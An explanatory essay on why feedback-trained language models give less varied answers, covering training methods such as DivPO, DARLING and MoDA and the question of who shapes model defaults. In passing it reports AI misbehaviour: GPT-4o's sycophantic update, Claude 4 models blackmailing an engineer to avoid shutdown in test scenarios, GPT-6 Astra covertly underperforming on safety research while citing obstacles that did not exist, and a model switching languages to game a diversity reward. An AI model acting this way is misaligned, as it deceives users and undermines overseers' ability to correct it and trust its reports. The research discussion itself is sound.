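Developers who train on pairs of answers can choose the pairs to encourage variety. Jack Lanchantin and others introduced diverse preference optimization (DivPO) in 2025. As *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it, DivPO treats rare, high-quality answers as preferred and common, low-quality answers as rejected, then trains with DPO.

Suppose a model writes 16 story openings. Six are good, and five of those are set in a lighthouse and one during a bus strike. Of the ten weak openings, eight have a lighthouse. DivPO would pair the bus strike opening, as the preferred example, with a weak lighthouse opening, as the rejected one. Training would then raise the probability of the bus strike opening relative to the weak lighthouse opening. The good lighthouse openings could also lose some probability because they resemble the rejected example, even though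 they aren't rejected themselves.

DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that Tianjian Li and others introduced the same year, multiplies an answer's quality score by a measure of how different the answer is. For example, a good but ordinary answer with a quality of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.18, while a slightly worse but unusual one with 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.48. Nonsense with a quality of 0 gets no reward, however unusual it is. If the scores were added instead, nonsense with a difference of 1 would get 1.0, almost as much as the ordinary answer's 1.1.

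*Forty Shades of Blue* tested this danger by training with added scores. A low weight on variety produced only a modest gain, while higher weights increased variety more but lowered accuracy when the model was asked for diverse answers.

### Separate roles for separate answers

The method that *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces, MoDA, trains one model to answer in six numbered roles. The system prompt contains nothing more specific than "You are role 3". For each training prompt, the model writes one answer in each role, and the answers earn

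reward = quality + weight · gate · distance to the most similar other answer − penalties

The gate is 1 if the answer's quality score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no bonus for being unusual. The researchers set the threshold separately for each prompt, using the scores of five answers from the original model. Comparing each answer with the one most similar to it prevents five near-identical answers from all getting a bonus because a sixth is different. The penalties discourage answers that are too long, mention the role, or switch languages. The model had learned to switch languages as one way of making its answers look different.

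When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, MoDA named 40 different shades and the original model, Qwen3-8B, named 18. The table compares the training methods on the same model with its reasoning mode off. The diversity scores are averages over two tests of scientific ideas and two of open-ended or creative requests. Accuracy is the average over seven general tests.

| Training | Embedding distance | Entailment-based diversity | Accuracy |
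|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.164 | 0.427 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, its own recipe | 0.229 | 0.439 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, MoDA's training prompts | 0.312 | 0.477 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 0.453 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 0.482 | 73.2% |

MoDA leads by a wide margin on embedding distance, which is the kind of difference its reward measures, but only by a small one on the entailment-based score. All the models received role prompts in the diversity tests, but only MoDA had trained with them. MoDA's developers also ran the competing methods themselves, so DivPO and DARLING might do better if their own developers ran them.

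More than four fifths of the average accuracy gain came from HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, two multiple-choice tests on which the original model had done badly. Scores on school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following changed by about two points or less.

MoDA also added little variety in one of the four diversity tests, which asked for the title and abstract of a future research paper. Embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. With the reasoning mode on, average embedding distance rose fourfold, from 0.174 to 0.695, but quality on one creative test fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

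The training matters more for diversity than the role numbers do. With the same role prompts, MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than the original model's. Rewarding only quality reduced diversity below the level that role prompts alone produced, while rewarding only diversity made accuracy collapse in the role-based mode.

Users of such a model can leave out the role to get a single answer, or run several roles to get a varied set. Choosing a particular role is much harder, because its number does not describe the answer it will produce. Some roles developed recognisable habits, but training does not give "role 3" a fixed meaning across prompts, so a user can ask for another answer but not for a darker or more technical one. Hand-written personas would be easier to choose between, but in the researchers' test they produced less variety than the numbered roles.

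The differences between roles can also be shallow. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of the best, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but three of the titles began with "The Night", and one of the books, a Michael Connelly thriller, is a doubtful answer.

*PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, also trains a model to produce different correct solutions on request. It then applies reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and reports that variety survived better than after ordinary SFT. This could address a weakness of reward-based remedies, which can reinforce a rare approach only if the model still produces it. Spectrum Tuning likewise widens the range of valid answers before any feedback training.

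### Has the variety gone, or is it harder to reach?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. The success of verbalized sampling does not necessarily contradict this, because the two studies tested different things.

Karouzos and colleagues base the conclusion on their test of the Think models without written reasoning. That test compared separate replies to ordinary prompts, so it measures the variety people get by default. Verbalized sampling changes the prompt to ask for a batch of alternatives, and the model can avoid repeating itself because it writes each answer after the earlier ones. Its results show how much variety people can get when they ask for it.

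The studies roughly agree about default behavior, since both found large losses of variety in creative writing with ordinary prompts. Verbalized sampling doesn't help the many users who ask an ordinary question and never see the alternatives.

The conclusion is still too broad for the experiment behind it, and even that experiment produced exceptions to it. On summaries of Reddit posts, suppressing the Think model's reasoning doubled the embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the share of summaries that an AI judge preferred to the human-written ones fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the added variety may have been error.

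Other results support a weaker version of the claim, that prompting recovers only part of the loss. For Tülu 3, verbalized sampling offset almost all the further narrowing that DPO caused under ordinary prompts. But the diversity score with verbalized sampling was already around 30% after SFT, well below the base model's 45.4%. Some of the missing 15 points may be rambling that isn't worth recovering. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides evidence that some of the loss lies in the weights. Its method restores selected layers of a post-trained model to recover diversity. Even when every model in the comparison used verbalized sampling, the restored models gave the most varied answers in all three model families, with few errors.

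A fairer test would compare many answers from the base model with the same number from verbalized sampling, each picked at random from a separate reply. If the verbalized sampling answers were still varied, the prompt would have widened the distribution itself, but if the same few answers recurred, it would only have made the model list them together.

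## Who decides what feedback-trained models produce?

Users can recover some variety by changing their prompts, but only developers can change the reward or the training data. Anyone who asks an ordinary question gets the default behaviour that the developer's choices produced. Raters and users influence those choices, and training also has effects that nobody chose.

### From guidelines to a default

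OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their weights shapes the model's behaviour.

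OpenAI then decides whether to release the resulting model. Automated tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it feels right. A small group of users tries the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

Less visible decisions come earlier, when someone writes the raters' instructions and chooses which ratings to keep. HPSv3's developers, for example, discarded contested comparisons. By the time users see a model, they can change only their prompts and whatever settings the product offers.

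### Raters, written principles and clicks

Developers who hire raters have fairly direct control, because they select the raters and tell them what to value. But a small group's tastes and interpretation of the instructions then stand in for everyone's.

With AI feedback, much of the control comes from written principles. A developer can change one principle and have a model judge all the examples again at little cost. If the developer publishes the principles, outsiders can read and criticise them, which is much harder with the habits of human raters. However, the judging model still has to interpret the principles.

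*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) shows how much a model's interpretation of written principles matters. The researchers had Claude answer users' questions about ethical dilemmas, then rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting. The experiment used supervised training on AI-revised examples, so it does not test reinforcement learning from AI judgments. It does show that a written text can give developers considerable control if a capable model applies it carefully.

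Users' clicks are plentiful and come from people with real needs, but they aren't guided by shared standards. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at the time, not that it was true or good for them. People who click may also have different tastes from those who do not.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

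The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

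A hypothetical example shows how reweighting could have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The combined reward is

w · main reward + (1 − w) · user approval

| Weight on main reward (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The flattering answer now scores higher, though neither answer has changed. If the reference model gives both equally often and β is 0.02, the optimal policy goes from giving the candid answer about 55 times as often as the flattering one to giving the flattering answer about 7 times as often as the candid one.

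None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had rewarded. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good.

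The behaviour also contradicted OpenAI's published intentions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec has an entire section against sycophancy. A written principle has little effect if training rewards something else and nobody tests whether the model follows it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings. The case is therefore good evidence that a harmful change can get through testing when users approve of it, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. It also shows that a model can respond to users without giving them control. A sycophantic model adapts its answers to each user's opinions, but a user who wants an honest judgment of a business plan is less likely to get one.

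### How far do developers get what they train for?

Developers can also fail to get a behaviour they train for directly. Kutasov and colleagues studied Claude 4 models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down, and the models sometimes did so. The researchers mainly blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all the feedback training for harmlessness had used ordinary conversations, while the scenarios had the model acting with software tools. There, the model apparently fell back on patterns from its base training data, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

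Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test lowered its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. Examples of an AI answering users' questions about their own dilemmas achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in them was only giving advice.

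| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

A low score in these scenarios did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on examples similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice also did best in an audit. A developer who trains a model on its own test can therefore become unable to detect a problem that still exists.

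The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These experiments used Anthropic's own models and tests, so the methods may work less well elsewhere.

However, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

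Training can also produce behaviour that nobody requested. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on some AI safety research without telling the user. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist.

OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Astra completed 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like research on AI capabilities. The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to six percentage points as training continued.

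In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in that training rated covert underperformance higher than full effort or open refusal. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the gap. Subtracting the effect of a supervised fine-tuning dataset from the finished model's weights removed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone was responsible.

OpenAI says the simplest explanation is excessive caution. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. When the researchers excluded every attempt in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. They found no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically.

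The result shows a limit on developers' control, since OpenAI trained the model and saw the gap grow but could not identify its cause. Users also lose control when a model quietly reduces its work, because they may conclude that the task was impossible instead of rephrasing the request or using another model, as they could after an open refusal.

### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that switching between companies' models may give users less variety than they would expect if each model had a different default. The researchers built a dataset, Infinity-Chat, of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They then sampled 50 answers to each of 100 requests from more than 70 models and compared the answers' embeddings to measure their similarity.

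Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies in different countries, had an average similarity of 0.81 and sometimes used the same phrases in a product description. Two Qwen models once produced the same motto for a social media page, although models from one family might be expected to agree more often.

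These scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to one request will share a topic and vocabulary. They therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

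This objection does not account for the whole effect. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Their best-known example was also more uniform than they had described. They reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so it is a poor guide to open-ended requests in general.

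Neither study measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. People have long compared time to a river, and a group of them might do it nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues leave open why the models are similar. They did not compare the models before and after feedback training, so the similarity cannot be attributed to that training alone. Different developers train their base models on overlapping text, which could make the same metaphors common in their output before any post-training. Many developers also fine-tune on text from other companies' models, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. Testing several companies' base models, and then each later version, would show at which stage their answers converge.

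The same researchers also collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or pair of answers. They compared these with scores from reward models, language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that language models gave to the answers. All three agreed less well with the average human rating when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good.

Part of that drop is expected. If all the answers have similar average ratings, small random differences strongly affect their ranking, so even a good reward model will look worse. The finding still matters for training, because a reward model that scores equally popular answers differently creates a preference the raters did not have, and a small β magnifies it. Using AI judges does not avoid the problem, since their agreement with people also fell.

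### What happens to people's writing?

Narrow defaults matter more if they also narrow what people write. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to write short opinion essays on ten topics, such as whether it is selfish to pursue risky sports. In each session, a participant wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with the feedback-trained InstructGPT, in random order. This produced 300 essays, ten for each combination of topic and condition.

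When writers pressed the tab key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but were free to reject them all. They used GPT-3 and InstructGPT to a similar extent, accepting about 70% of suggestions from each. GPT-3 contributed 36% of the characters in the essays and InstructGPT 32%.

Padmakumar and He summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how similar it was, on average, to the others on the same topic:

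similarity of essay d = Σ sim(d, d′) / (n − 1)

Here d′ is each of the other essays, n is the number of essays on the topic in that condition, and sim measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also grouped equivalent key points and counted how many distinct points remained.

| Condition | Similarity between essays | Different key points, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
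| Writing alone | 0.154 | 79.2% |
| With GPT-3 | 0.158 | 77.9% |
| With InstructGPT | 0.166 | 73.8% |

Essays that people wrote with InstructGPT were about 8% more similar to each other than essays people wrote alone, a small but statistically significant increase. GPT-3 had no significant effect. The share of distinct key points depends on how closely two points must match to count as equivalent, but the InstructGPT essays had the lowest share at every setting the researchers tried.

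The platform recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the writers' words from the model's. The writers repeated phrases about as often with either model as they did alone. The extra similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text. Its five suggestions were also more alike than GPT-3's (average similarity 0.20 versus 0.11). The writers had not started to imitate the model within a single session, though longer use could have a different effect.

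This is fairly good evidence that a post-trained assistant can make a group's writing more uniform, but it does not isolate the effect of feedback training, because InstructGPT had also been through SFT, which can narrow a model's output by itself. Both models are now old, and writers today often ask a chatbot for a whole draft or an outline instead of the next few words. Their work might become more alike than these essays did if they keep most of what the model writes, or less alike if they give it detailed instructions.

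Each writer had full control over their own essay, yet the collection became less varied without anyone choosing that outcome. A writer who accepts a good suggestion cannot tell that others are accepting a similar one.

Individual writers may benefit even as the group's work becomes more uniform. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* that stories written with AI ideas were better individually but more similar to one another. They did not compare a base model with a feedback-trained one, so their result concerns AI assistance in general. Padmakumar and He found no clear difference in quality between their three conditions, but they rated only ten essays from each.

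### More choice, wider feedback or several models

One response is to keep a shared default but make it easier to change. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The company planned to let users choose from several default personalities and give feedback in real time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. This could help people who know what they want, if training has left the model steerable. The developer would still decide which personalities to offer, and learning from each person's immediate approval could make the model flatter users again.

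Providers could also add variety without asking users to do anything, because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a company can reword requests before they reach the model. In their tests, prompts that asked for less predictable metaphors lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% among the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change that could have been due to chance, and they did not measure quality.

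A second proposal is to collect feedback from more varied groups. Neowin reports that OpenAI was exploring ways to give the public a more democratic say over ChatGPT's defaults. Wider participation could make a default more legitimate and reveal objections that a small group of raters would miss. It might not make outputs more varied, because a reward model that merges everyone's preferences can still give the highest scores to a single kind of answer. Jiang and colleagues argue for learning individual preferences, since sorting people by nationality or age relies on stereotypes.

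Developers could instead offer several models trained towards different values, or combine such models in one system. This would preserve disagreements as differences between models instead of averaging them out. However, Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models with similar training may not be very varied. Models trained with different constitutions but the same base model and examples might give different answers to contested moral questions and still use the same metaphors, such as comparing time to a river. Training and testing several models would also cost more.

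A single answer can also contain several views. If someone asks whether rich countries should accept more immigrants, a model could set out the main positions every time. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers reasonable. Such a model would have low per-prompt diversity, but each user would see more than one side. The developer would still have to decide which positions to include.

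### The case for a narrow default

Variety is undesirable when some of the possible answers are harmful. A patient who asks about a dangerous combination of drugs should get the same warning every time, and an agent should not blackmail people even one time in a hundred. Rare errors can also affect many people when a model is widely used. If 500 million people each asked one question a week and one answer in 100,000 was dangerous, 5,000 people would receive a dangerous answer every week.

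A predictable model is easier to test before release, and a company can more easily explain what it intended and correct mistakes. Businesses that build products on a model need its behavior to stay much the same over time. Consistency can also be fairer, since the quality of advice people get for the same legal problem should not depend on chance.

These arguments support narrow limits on harmful conduct and factual error, but they give little reason for every story to have the same setting. Developers could reward consistency for medical advice and variety for fiction, though many requests fall between the two. Someone who asks how to discipline a child, for example, needs protection from dangerous advice but may also want to hear about different parenting traditions. The developer has to decide which views are acceptable, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell which ones the developer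 excluded.
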